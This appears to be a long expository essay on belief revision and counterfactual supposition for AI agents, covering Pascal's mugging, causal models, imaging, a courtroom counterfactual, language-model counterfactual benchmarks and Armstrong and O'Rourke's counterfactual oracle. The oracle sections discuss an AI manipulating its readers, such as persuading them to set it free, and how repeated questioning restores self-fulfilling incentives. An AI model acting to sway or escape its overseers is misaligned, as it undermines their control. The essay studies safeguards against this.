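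In *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, the logician Makinson (2011) discusses a similar proposal, which he credits to Jonny Blamey. If a statement with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.01, turns out to be true, the agent may need to move to a probability function that made it less surprising, and only then apply the ratio formula. Makinson calls this "hyper-revisionary" and points out that it separates accepting a statement from supposing it. The forecasting system has a reason to doubt the broken-line model if it learns that the log shows "read", but not if it only supposes this. It could therefore answer 20% when it supposes the log shows "read" and 100% when it sees that entry. Makinson doesn't say how to find the new function, but Ortoleva's prior over priors provides a way.

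### Priors too small for any evidence to overcome

Sometimes a model is wrong because one of its probabilities is far too small. In the forum post *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars and promises in return to save a googolplex of lives with powers from outside our universe. A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10^100, so paying has an enormous expected value unless the promise is almost unimaginably improbable. An agent can justify refusing by setting its prior probability of being able to help N people at about one in N.

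The stranger then tears open the sky, but the person still refuses. The evidence would have to favour the stranger's story by about a googolplex to one, and human senses can't provide evidence that strong. It would always be more probable that the person's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the experience. The person's tiny prior therefore has the same effect as a prior of zero, and a delusion explains every observation, just as the undetectable forger did in the noisy-wire example. The same person would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people.

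Yudkowsky considers having the person pay while still disbelieving the story. If the torn sky favours the story by a billion to one, the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, which easily justifies paying five dollars. This person responds to the evidence, but pays while almost certain that the money will do no good. An agent with a restricted objective likewise acts on a possibility it considers almost certainly false. Yudkowsky finds the argument for paying suspicious and prefers another answer.

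Yudkowsky treats very strong evidence for something very improbable as a reason to re-examine the prior. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 10^−100 and the evidence favours it by 10^10 to one. Conditioning gives a probability of about 10^−90. Yudkowsky thinks a sensible person would instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the prior was a mistake, since someone with well-calibrated priors should almost never be in this position. He accepts that this update is not Bayesian and is logically incoherent, but defends it on the grounds that anyone with limited computing power can be wrong about what their own assumptions imply. As in Makinson's distinction, the person has to see the evidence before revising the prior, so the stranger can't get the money by asking the person to imagine the sky opening.

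Yudkowsky suggests giving an AI this willingness to reconsider, along with a prior that penalises both complicated hypotheses and hypotheses that give one agent enormous influence. He concedes that the willingness to reconsider is "formally a tad underspecified" and calls the whole problem wide open. He gives no threshold for reconsidering and no method for choosing the new prior. Ortoleva's rule has both, but it can only choose among priors the agent already has, whereas Yudkowsky's astonished person has no replacement ready and asks the stranger to explain.

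### Causal models and the evidence an agent never sees

An agent may also be wrong about what its own actions cause, and its choices then help determine whether it discovers the mistake. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that are uncertain which causal model is true. A causal model consists of variables and equations that show how some variables depend on others. Factors outside the model, which may be random, set the remaining variables. In each period the agent sets some variables and observes others. It values an action for its immediate utility and for what it might learn from the result.

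Evidence is inexplicable if no model the agent currently thinks possible could have produced it. When the agent sees such evidence, it uses a conditional probability system to move to models that could have. It never drops a model for making the evidence merely improbable, so its threshold for dropping one is in effect a probability of zero.

In the first example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. The governor's model includes people hunting cobras for the money but not people breeding them. Halpern and colleagues set the cobra population without a bounty at 1, which gives a utility of −2. The governor expects hunting to reduce the population to 0, for a utility of −1. In fact, people breed cobras and some of the snakes escape, so the population rises to 2 and the utility is −5. The governor cannot explain this with the original model, so the governor adopts the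 true model and withdraws the bounty.

The second example is an invented tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun will not rise otherwise. They expect a utility of 9 if they perform it and 0 if they don't. The sun rises each day as they predicted. Skipping the ritual once would refute their belief, but they see no reason to skip it. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, because the action that seems best to the agent produces only evidence that doesn't change its beliefs. They prove that if nothing is random, and the true model is among those the agent could fall back on, its behaviour always ends in a steady state, though its beliefs may still be false, as the tribe's are.

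If chance plays a part, the agent may never settle on one model. In the third example, it can choose right or left, and each choice either succeeds or fails. One of its models gives right a 75% chance of success and left a 50% chance, and the other model reverses these. In fact, both succeed half the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, it succeeds half the time, as the second model predicts, so it becomes confident in that model and changes to left. Left then also succeeds half the time, which favours the first model, so the agent changes back to right. It keeps switching forever. Both models allow every possible result, so no observation rules either of them out.

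A positive threshold could end this. If right succeeds only 50 times in 100 attempts, that would discredit the first model, under which the probability of a result that poor is less than one in ten million. A hundred attempts at left would discredit the second model in the same way. The agent would then look for a third model, but it might not have one.

None of these agents ever suspects that all its current models might be wrong, even if it has already abandoned several. Halpern and colleagues call an agent that does suspect this introspectively unaware. It expects that something unforeseeable may happen but cannot say what. Its value for an action a is

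V(a) = s(a) × v + [1 − s(a)] × K(a)

where s(a) is its estimate of the chance that the action leads to an inexplicable result, v is its guess at what such a discovery would be worth, and K(a) is the value it expects if there is no such result. K(a) includes the chance of surprises in later periods. Halpern and colleagues note that the prospect of a surprise affects the choice only when the familiar options are poor. The tribe would miss a ritual only if it thought a discovery likely and valuable enough to risk a day without sun.

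### What a threshold costs

Any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Makinson says that no cut-off could suit every case, because the right one depends on context, purpose and subject. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, objects more strongly that Ortoleva's axioms allow thresholds arbitrarily close to one and put almost no limits on how an agent's beliefs can change unless the agent gives some worlds probability zero. This is a serious problem for an economist who wants to predict people's behaviour from the axioms. It matters less to a designer, who chooses the threshold and the prior over priors, but an outsider learns very little from knowing that an agent follows the rule.

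An agent that uses a threshold can also reject a true model. If noise overwrites the signal on the noisy wire with 100 random digits, every code has a probability of 2^−100. An agent that tested its noise model on the exact code would therefore reject the model whatever code arrived. Weinstein's remedy is to limit the total probability of rejecting a true model. The agent chooses in advance which improbable results would make it change its mind. For instance, it could decide to reject the noise model only if the code is ON.

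Whether the agent drops its model can also depend on whether it sees the evidence all at once or in parts. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and the model gives two independent log entries a probability of 0.2 each. The agent keeps the model if it sees the entries separately, but drops it if it sees them together, because their joint probability is 0.04. Anyone who controls the timing of the evidence can therefore influence which model the agent uses.

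Changing models also makes an agent inconsistent over time, and an opponent can exploit this. Suppose the forecasting system values money in every world and starts with the broken-line model. Before opening the log, it accepts a bet that applies only if the log shows "read". The bet wins 25 if a fault erased the message and loses 90 if an operator read it, which is favourable because the system puts the probability of an operator having read it at 20%. When the log shows "read", the system becomes certain that an operator read the message, so it accepts a second bet that wins 80 if one did and loses 35 if not. Together, the bets lose 10 whether or not an operator read the message.

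The system loses nothing if the log shows "unread", but its opponent can change that by adding a third bet at the start. This bet pays the system 9.90 if the log shows "read" and costs it 0.10 otherwise, which is fair if "read" has a probability of 1%. With all three bets, the system loses 0.10 whatever the log shows. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

Weinstein proves that the guaranteed loss can't exceed the agent's initial probability of changing models multiplied by the most it could win or lose on bets made after a change. Here the limit is 1% of 80, or 0.80. If an agent initially has a 5% probability of changing models, and can't win or lose more than $100 on bets made afterwards, no Dutch book can guarantee a loss of more than $5.

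The proof rules out only guaranteed losses, and it relies on the agent's own estimate of how often it will change models. If the line is working, the log shows "read" nine times in ten. An opponent who knows this can leave out the third bet and win 10 almost every time.

Averaging over every model from the start would avoid Dutch books, but Weinstein doubts that anyone could do it. A person who is certain that a coin is fair must still give even odds on the next toss after 100 heads in a row. Allowing for biased coins solves that problem, but a long sequence that alternates perfectly between heads and tails will then persuade the person that the coin is fair and unpredictable. The person would have to think of every such pattern beforehand, which Weinstein compares to making a chess player choose an entire strategy before the first move. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets,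 Faure and Renou, 2025) also shows that other ways of updating can do better than Bayes' rule when the model is wrong, though it does not establish that a threshold rule will.

### Replacing the model of an agent with a restricted objective

None of these rules would have changed the forecasting system's behaviour in the original example, because its model gave a log entry of "read" a probability of 90.1%, far above any sensible threshold. The fault was in the system's goal, not its beliefs. When a designer deliberately restricts an objective, the agent often expects the evidence that causes the problem.

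The designers could apply the test to the target worlds alone, where "read" had a probability of only 1%. This would be a useful warning that the agent was about to act on an unlikely explanation, but it would not give the agent a better model, because the agent already has one.

Replacing the model can help an agent more if it starts with a bad one. Suppose the system has the three models above and its original restricted objective, under which checking is worth 10 in world C and 2 in world D, and refining is worth 2 in C and 8 in D.

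| Rule after the log shows "read" | Probability of a reader | Value of checking | Value of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition the broken-line model | 20% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Average all three models | 76% | 1.95 | 0.81 |
| Ortoleva's rule | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Ortoleva's rule, but only with models that leave a target world | 0% | 10 | 2 |

If the line is working, Ortoleva's rule gives the system the most accurate beliefs but no reason to act. The new model would help an agent with an ordinary goal, but nothing this system cares about is at stake in it. If the new model allowed for rare forgeries and log faults, as the original table did, the system would still check the data, even though it would be almost certain that there is a reader.

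A designer might try to prevent the tie by letting the agent adopt only models that leave it a target world. This rules out the working-line model. The intruder model then scores higher than the broken-line model, 0.016 to 0.009, so the agent becomes certain of a conspiracy. The restriction filters models as screened revision filtered individual beliefs, and it gives the agent false beliefs as well as strange behaviour.

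The diamond maximiser's goal may also be undefined on the new model. Ortoleva assumes that every prior covers the same set of worlds and that evidence never changes how the agent ranks outcomes. But a model based on quantum physics contains outcomes that the machine's definition of diamond doesn't cover, so the machine can't calculate an expected utility until someone reinterprets the goal. If its designers allow only models with basic carbon atoms, the machine returns to the hypothesis that a giant computer is simulating quantum physics. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by including utility as a variable in every causal model. That is reasonable for a governor who can see how badly a policy has turned out, but someone would have to write the diamond maximiser's utility equation for each new model of physics.

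Expecting unforeseeable surprises would break the tie without a new model, but in a worrying way. Suppose the forecasting system is certain of a reader, so its known options are all worth zero, now and later. Suppose also that it values an unforeseeable discovery at 1, and gives checking the data a 5% chance of producing one, compared with 0.1% for refining the forecast. In the formula above, the immediate chance of a surprise adds 0.05 to the value of checking and 0.001 to the value of refining. Other things being equal, the system will do whatever seems most likely to overturn its picture of the world. If it expected discoveries to be harmful, it would do whatever seemed least likely to produce one. Its designers would have to set these numbers for events that, by definition, they had not thought of.

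## Supposing a false fact without explaining away the evidence

All the rules so far make the agent look for worlds that fit its observations. If the agent must also assume something those observations contradict, only strange explanations for the observations remain. But people can work out what would follow from a statement they know to be false without explaining away the evidence against it, and judges sometimes ask jurors to do this. A designer might want an agent to do the same.

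In Armstrong's forum post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a man called RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist blurts out while giving evidence that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that RM's conviction for this is spent, meaning it no longer counts against him, and that the jury must act as if he had not been in the brawl. The brawl would show bad character, which, with the other evidence, would make RM almost certainly guilty. A juror who wants to obey has a problem, because the judge would hardly have given this instruction if there had been no brawl.

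Armstrong compares four ways to obey: conditioning, cutting causal links, moving to the closest world, and moving to the closest model that a non-expert would have.

### Conditioning on "no brawl"

Suppose the journalist and the judge make their statements if and only if RM was in the brawl, there is a conspiracy to frame RM, or both. RM was in the brawl with probability 0.2, and there is a conspiracy with probability 0.001, independently of the brawl. The numbers in this example are invented.

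| World | Statements? | Prior | After the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain brawl: RM fought, no conspiracy | Yes | 0.1998 | 0.9950 |
| Brawl and conspiracy | Yes | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Nothing happened: no brawl, no conspiracy | No | 0.7992 | 0 |
| Frame-up: no brawl, but a conspiracy | Yes | 0.0008 | 0.0040 |

Conditioning keeps every observation, so the juror discards the worlds with a brawl and the world without the statements. Only the frame-up remains, and the conspiracy becomes certain. If the juror instead sets the statements aside and conditions the prior on "no brawl", the frame-up has 0.0008 of the remaining 0.8 probability, so the conspiracy stays at 0.001.

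A conspiracy also suggests that RM is innocent because, as Armstrong points out, nobody needs to frame a guilty man. The judge wanted the jury to ignore evidence against RM, but conditioning turns it into evidence in RM's favour.

The result is less extreme if the statements could have an ordinary explanation. If the prior probability that the journalist and the judge had confused RM with someone else were 0.01, the odds rule would give the conspiracy a share of only about 9%. But a juror who trusted the court's records would think such a mistake much less likely.

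Conditioning treats the supposition almost as if the juror had learned it, but learning a fact usually also brings information about how one learned it. Lewis (1986), in a postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, gives the example "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it." This is reasonable, because a KGB that could install a president could presumably control the news too. Yet anyone who learned that Reagan worked for the KGB would believe it. Similarly, a juror who learned that there was no brawl might have learned it from an alibi, which would also cast doubt on the journalist. The judge's instruction instead suggests that there was a brawl.

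English has a separate form for suppositions that let the evidence change. In *Knowledge in the Face of Conspiracy Conditionals* (2020), Holguín discusses the sentence "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did." A speaker who says this still accepts that Kennedy was killed and infers that there was another killer. A speaker who says "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived" supposes that the death didn't happen either. According to Holguín, speakers normally use the first form when they don't know whether the "if" part is true, and the second when they know it is false. Armstrong's agent that could not believe in Kennedy's assassination reasoned in the first way, accepting that the films and witnesses existed and looking for another explanation for them.

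### Cutting the causal links

The second way to obey uses a causal model, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The juror deletes every arrow that leads into the brawl and sets the brawl to "false", as if something from outside had prevented it.

*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) shows the difference this makes with an office fire alarm. The probability of a fire is 0.5%. The alarm goes off in 98% of cases with a fire and 15% of cases without one. If an office worker conditions on the alarm going off, her probability for a fire rises to 3.2%. If she cuts the arrow from fire to alarm, as if a malfunction had set it off, that probability stays at 0.5%. Either way, her probability for an evacuation is 98%, because the alarm causes it.

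Cutting therefore protects the juror's beliefs about what led to the brawl, but it doesn't help with the courtroom statements, which are effects of the brawl. If the juror sets the brawl to "false" and still insists that the statements occurred, the conspiracy is the only other cause in the model that can explain them. Its probability is 0.001/(0.001 + 0), or 1, the same as with conditioning.

The two methods can treat other evidence differently. Suppose the jury has seen a tattoo that identifies RM as a member of the Montague gang, and knows that every member took part in the brawl. A juror who conditions has to explain how RM got the tattoo without being a member. Armstrong suggests a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep. A juror who believes in such a person may suspect that other strange things are going on, and so doubt that RM is guilty. A juror who cuts the arrow from membership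 to the brawl can leave RM in the gang, but then believes that every member took part, that RM is a member, and that RM did not take part.

If the brawl was an initiation ceremony, the arrow runs from the brawl to RM's membership, and the tattoo is one of the brawl's effects. Cutting the arrows into the brawl then no longer helps, and the juror has to suppose a mad tattooist after all. Armstrong argues that this problem is general, because most laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so people can draw many arrows either way. This seems too strong for the trial, where the jury could ask whether RM joined before or after the brawl. But an agent that doesn't know the order won't know what to infer. The dispute would matter less if a physical random event had decided whether RM fought, since RM's past would then be no evidence about the result.

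### Moving each world's probability to the nearest alternative

The third way drops the assumption that the juror's observations hold in the supposed world. The juror imagines a world in which there was no brawl, the journalist and the judge said nothing about one, and RM has no tattoo. The juror knows this world isn't real, but it is ordinary, so conspirators and mad tattooists are as unlikely in it as they usually are.

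The philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule of this kind in 1976, called imaging. To suppose A, the agent takes each world where A is false and moves all its probability to the nearest world where A is true. For any world w where A is true, the new probability is

P_A(w) = P(w) + [sum of P(v) over worlds v where A is false and whose nearest A-world is w]

Worlds where A is false end up with zero probability. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) repeats Lewis's example of three worlds with a probability of 1/3 each. A is true only in the first two, and the second is the nearest A-world to the third. Conditioning on A gives the first two worlds 1/2 each. Imaging gives them 1/3 and 2/3, because it moves all of the third world's probability to the second.

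Lewis thought that each rule made the smallest possible change, but in a different sense. Conditioning keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the surviving worlds, while imaging moves no probability further than necessary. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) connects conditioning with what logicians call revision, which corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, and imaging with what they call update, which adjusts them to a world that has changed.

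In the trial, the juror starts from the probabilities after the statements and supposes "no brawl". The nearest alternative to the plain brawl is presumably the world where nothing happened, so 0.9950 moves there. The nearest alternative to "brawl and conspiracy" is the frame-up, which gains 0.0010 and keeps its own 0.0040. The probability of a conspiracy is therefore 0.0050, the same as before the juror supposed anything. This is above the prior of 0.001 because the statements are weak evidence of a conspiracy.

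To see how this affects the verdict, suppose RM is guilty with probability 95% if there was a plain brawl, 60% if nothing happened, and 5% if there is a conspiracy.

| How the juror treats the brawl | Probability of conspiracy | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the judge | 0.5% | 94.5% |
| Conditions on "no brawl" and keeps the statements | 100% | 5% |
| Cuts the arrows into the brawl, then keeps the statements | 100% | 5% |
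| Drops the statements and conditions on "no brawl" | 0.1% | 59.9% |
| Images on "no brawl" | 0.5% | 59.7% |

The judge presumably wanted something like the last two rows.

Imaging also works where conditioning would divide by zero, because it only moves probability between worlds. In one version of the grain forecasting system, the prior left out forgeries and log faults, and all the actions tied once the log showed "read". If that system images on "a fault erased the message", all the probability moves to the only other world in its prior, where a fault erased the message and the log shows "unread". The system then refines the forecast, because that is the better action in that world.

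### Someone has to say which world is nearest

These calculations all depend on which world counts as nearest, and according to *About Updating* (2013), most criticism of imaging is about this idea of nearness. Schwarz, in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, calls the analysis "fairly empty, and therefore fairly safe". It can fit almost any judgement about what would have happened, because one can choose the distances between worlds to match that judgement.

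Measuring the distance between worlds by counting the facts that differ goes wrong even in the trial. The world where nothing happened has no brawl and no statements, and the frame-up has no brawl but does have a conspiracy, so both differ from the plain brawl in two ways. Lewis's original rule needs a single nearest world, so it can't handle the tie. Peter Gärdenfors later allowed the probability to go to several worlds, and *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) develops a more general framework for doing so. If the juror splits the plain brawl's probability evenly between the two, the conspiracy gets 50.2%, and the probability of guilt falls to 32%.

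Counting changes gives worse results when there is more evidence. Suppose ten separate records mention the brawl, and one conspiracy could have forged them all. Removing the brawl and all ten records takes eleven changes, whereas removing the brawl and adding the conspiracy takes two. A juror who counts changes will therefore choose the conspiracy. Lewis wrote, in an abstract reprinted in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, that no two worlds can differ in only one respect, and that one should look for the most similar worlds overall.

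A causal model can help to define what is similar. Gebharter and colleagues argue that imaging needs one, because the general version can turn any set of probabilities into any other, including one that changes beliefs about the past when it shouldn't. For the trial, a suitable method is the three-step definition of counterfactual reasoning by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Executable Counterfactuals*:

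1. Use everything observed to infer the hidden background. The juror gives a conspiracy a probability of 0.5%.
2. Set the supposed fact and leave the background alone. The juror sets the brawl to "false".
3. Work out the consequences again. The journalist and the judge now make their statements only if there is a conspiracy, which still has a probability of 0.5%.

This agrees with imaging. The earlier cutting method led the juror to infer a conspiracy because it used the statements after setting the brawl to "false". Here the juror uses the statements first, then sets the brawl to "false" and lets the statements change.

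The designer still has to choose the right causal model, and evidence may not show which one is right. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) that two models can predict the same result for every possible experiment and still give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case.

Imaging also has trouble with suppositions that the agent should hold only partly. The agent could mix the results of imaging on a statement and on its negation, weighted by how strongly it should suppose each. Eva and Hartmann prove that this can make the agent less confident of a conclusion when it becomes more confident of the premises that imply it. In an invented example, the probability that both "it rained" and "if it rained, the match was off" are true is 0.1, and the probability that the match was off is 0.9, mostly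 for other reasons. Raising the first probability to 0.2 can lower the second to 0.84. Eva and Hartmann also prove that no way of dividing probability among the nearest worlds always avoids this problem.

### Reasoning like someone who knows less

Moving to the closest world is plausible when the juror has to change only a few observations. But the juror might be an old friend of RM's who saw RM plan the brawl, watched it happen and discussed the videos afterwards. A world without the brawl would have to differ from this juror's memories in many ways, and it isn't clear what RM would be like in it.

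Armstrong suggests that such a juror should borrow the model of someone who isn't an expert on RM. A typical juror would know only that taking part in a brawl reflects badly on an accused person, and could easily disregard the brawl. Experts in other fields have the same difficulty. Most people could easily assume that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist who knows that it was about 66 million would have to set aside a lifetime of work with fossils.

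Which non-expert to imitate depends on why the false fact is being supposed. If a television commentator said 55 million years, the palaeontologist might only need to imagine that the commentator was well informed, and could ignore the fossils. If the question is whether palaeontologists are hiding the true date, the palaeontologist should think like an outsider who doesn't know what they discuss in private. In the trial, the purpose is to give RM a fair hearing. One reader replied, correctly, that most of the difficulty lies in getting a program to find this common-sense model. Armstrong does not offer a method for doing so.

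Another reader proposed a partial solution for AI systems. The main system could create a second agent and give it only the permitted observations, including the allowed evidence and general life experience, but nothing else about RM. A human juror cannot do this and, having heard about the brawl, may notice small signs of gang membership in everything RM does, whereas the second agent would never have heard about it. This is the most practical of the suggestions, since it needs no measure of distance, but someone has to decide which observations to allow. They would have to exclude the judge's instruction and any later testimony that refers to it.

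### Missing a real intruder

The original forecasting system, which allowed for forgeries and log faults, could use either method. If it images on "a fault erased the message", and the nearest alternative to the ordinary world is the one where the log shows "unread", then refining the forecast is worth 8.0 and checking the data is worth 2.0. If it instead asks a copy that has never seen the log to do the work, supposing that a fault erased the message, the values are 8.0 and 2.1. With either method, the system refines the forecast instead of looking for an intruder.

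But sometimes there is an intruder. Suppose the log also shows a login from an unknown address, which is ten thousand times as likely if somebody has broken in than if nobody has. The system's real probability for an intruder is now about 90%. If it images from its current beliefs, it keeps that 90%. Checking is then worth 9.2 and refining 2.6, so it checks the data. The copy without the log has no record of the login and continues the forecast.

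Imaging is safer in this case because it changes only the worlds that conflict with the supposition. But it has a similar weakness with evidence that depends on the supposition being false. If an operator reads the forecast and writes back to warn of a serious error, the system still supposes that nobody read it. In the nearest world where that is true, nobody sent the warning, so the system has no reason to act on it. The designers could add an exception for warnings, but the system would need to recognise them without using the observations it has set aside.

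### Changing one fact in a text

When designers instruct a language model in words, such as "act as if this had not happened", the model has to decide what else should change. Recent experiments test how well models do this.

Vashishtha and colleagues tested models on short computer programs with a hidden number. For example, one program takes an input x and has a hidden number r between 2 and 8. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. The model is told that an input of 10 gave −4 and asked what an input of 20 would have given. It has to infer that r was 6, keep it at 6, and answer 120. In an easier version of the task, the researchers told the model the hidden number. Accuracy was 25–40% lower when the model had to infer it, even for strong models of 2025 such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models usually failed at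 the first step, inferring the hidden number.

Smaller models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning improved on programs like those in their training but did worse on new kinds. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised accuracy on programs to 1.5 to 2 times its original level and also improved results on word problems.

Unlike programs, stories may have more than one correct answer. Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues wrote 2,377 short scenarios for *CoBe* and asked models to rewrite each one as it would have gone if one fact had been different. The three leading models they tested (GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which all now have successors) averaged 53.94%, and the much smaller Gemma-27B scored 48.48%. The requests used wording like "what would have happened", and changing the phrasing made almost no difference, so the grammatical distinction that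 Holguín describes was not enough to get the intended reading.

The most common mistake was to change things that the altered fact had not caused. In one scenario, steel with a very high carbon content becomes brittle and fractures in the forge. When asked what would have happened if it had not fractured, Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the steel would have had a suitable carbon content. In the expected answer, the steel is still brittle but survives. In another scenario, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. When asked to suppose that the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy, the same model answered that the bone would not have been broken. In the expected answer, the bone is still broken and the hospital staff question the decision.

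The juror keeps the evidence and invents a conspiracy to explain it, but the models make the opposite mistake and change the causes until the new fact seems normal. If an agent did the same when its operators told it to suppose that a machine had not failed, it might also assume that the machine had no defect.

Some of the scoring is debatable. In one scenario, the narrator hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. Asked to suppose plentiful parking, GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise. Raghavan and colleagues marked this wrong because the ceremony was in the morning anyway, but many readers would think the narrator left early because of the parking. Armstrong's closest world would also violate the scoring rule if joining the gang led to the brawl, because taking RM out of the gang would then change a cause of the supposed fact.

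Editing a model directly can also change more than the designer intended. Ravfogel and colleagues studied an older model, GPT2-XL, after an edit meant to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. A language model picks each word partly at random, so they inferred random numbers that could have produced a given sentence and reused them in the edited model. Any difference between the original sentence and the new one then came from the edit. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% placed it in Rome afterwards. In one sentence, the edit also changed the museum's founding date from 1308 to 1108 and its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

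## Choosing the event so that supposing it leaves the past unchanged

An agent that supposes a false fact may change too much else along with it, as the language models did. A designer who gets to choose the fact can pick one that requires few other changes. Armstrong stated the condition that such an event should meet. Write X for the event, B for any earlier fact and A for any later one. Supposing X should leave the agent's beliefs about the past almost as they were:

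P(B | X) ≈ P(B)

Beliefs about the future may change freely, so P(A | X) can be quite different from P(A).

The grain forecasting system can fail this test because its target worlds begin with a fault on the line. Suppose there are storms on 5% of days, and faults erase the message on 40% of stormy days and 1% of other days. (Numbers here and below are invented unless a source is named.) Faults then happen on 2.95% of days, and 68% of those days are stormy. If grain costs 260 after a storm and 200 otherwise, the average price is 203, but a system that earns credit only when a fault erases its message will forecast 241. That forecast is wrong even though the fault is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call unriggable, since the system can't cause storms or faults.

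Bayes' theorem puts the condition in a form that is easier to check:

P(B | X) / P(B) = P(X | B) / P(X)

A storm makes a fault 13.6 times as probable as usual, so supposing a fault makes a storm 13.6 times as probable. If the supposed event X is equally probable whatever happened earlier, both ratios are one, and supposing X doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the past. The designers therefore have to find an event whose probability doesn't depend on anything earlier, but they don't have to list everything the agent believes about the past.

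### Building a scrambling point

A scrambling point is a random step that separates an event from its past. The one in the Kennedy example joined two pasts to a single future. An oracle needs the reverse, with one past leading to two futures, one where people read its answer and one where they don't. The Kennedy agent could look for its miracle after the shooting, but an oracle's designers have to build one in advance that works for every past the oracle considers realistic.

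This is why Armstrong keeps returning to noisy wires, quantum events and chaotic processes. Tiny disturbances decide their results, which the agent can't predict from anything it observes beforehand. The process doesn't have to be truly random, as long as the agent can't predict it. Suppose the designers stop relying on line faults and install a device that uses measurements of a radioactive source to decide which 1% of messages to erase. Storms don't affect the source, so supposing an erasure leaves the probability of a storm at 5% and the forecast at 203.

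Very rare events make poor scrambling points, because another cause may be more likely to produce the same result. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the device is stuck and erases every message. If it normally erases 1% of messages, supposing an erasure raises the probability that it is stuck to about 1%. If it normally erases one message in a million, that probability rises to about 99%, so the oracle forecasts for a world in which the device is broken.

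### One episode of a counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a question-answering system around an event of this kind and called it a counterfactual oracle. One episode has five steps:

1. Somebody asks about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer o, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer or release it.
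4. If the draw releases the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

A suitable reward in step 5 is −(F − o)². If the draw erases answers with probability p, the oracle's expected reward is

−p × [variance of F given erasure + (E(F | erasure) − o)²]

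where E(F | erasure) is the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. Only the last term depends on the answer, so the oracle does best by answering E(F | erasure). It can't shift that average, because nobody sees what it wrote. An answer that persuaded its readers to set the oracle free would earn nothing, since the oracle is paid only when it has no readers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the design as two linked worlds, one actual and one imagined. The actual world has no effect on the reward in their diagram, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

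The argument assumes that the oracle cares only about the current episode and can't tamper with the automatic scoring. The scoring also has to be possible when nobody has read the answer. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even after the answer is erased.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network as the oracle. Without a published prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the published ones, as it should under this design. An oracle rewarded for making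 its published predictions come true would have predicted 10.5 for that company, the solution to o = 4.2 + 0.6o.

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes a counterfactual oracle in machine-learning terms as a system that keeps learning while in use, from episodes chosen at random. The AI researcher Paul Christiano explains why that helps in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Ordinary training data go out of date, and they contain accidental patterns that don't hold later. If the random choice comes after the system has answered, the system can't treat training cases differently from the rest. The method is slow, though. With p at 0.01, the oracle learns from one question in a hundred, and its users never see its answer to that question.

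Armstrong later described a version that needs no reward. The oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever the draw erases a prediction, an erasure mark appears in the oracle's record. The oracle makes every prediction as if that mark were about to appear. If no information leaks out, then for any two predictions

P(next observation | history, mark, first prediction) = P(next observation | history, mark, second prediction)

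so the oracle doesn't have to search for a prediction that makes itself true. The operators can also run the same predictor without the mark and compare the results. For the company above, the predictor would give 6 with the mark and 10.5 without it, and a gap that large warns them that publishing a forecast would change the outcome.

### Asking again after an erasure

People who lose an answer will want to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against it. In the company example, suppose the users turn to a second oracle whenever the draw erases the first one's answer. The first oracle then has to predict what will happen when people have probably read the second oracle's answer. If the second oracle says 6, the first oracle's best answer is 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8, or 7.78. If the users are also willing to try a third oracle, the first oracle's best answer rises to 8.86. If they keep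 asking until they get an answer, they always read one eventually. If the oracles all reason alike, their answer o must then satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was supposed to prevent.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen in practice, because operators will want answers to all their questions and will repeat or rephrase those whose answers were erased. Even the answer to a different question can reveal the erased answer if the two are logically connected.

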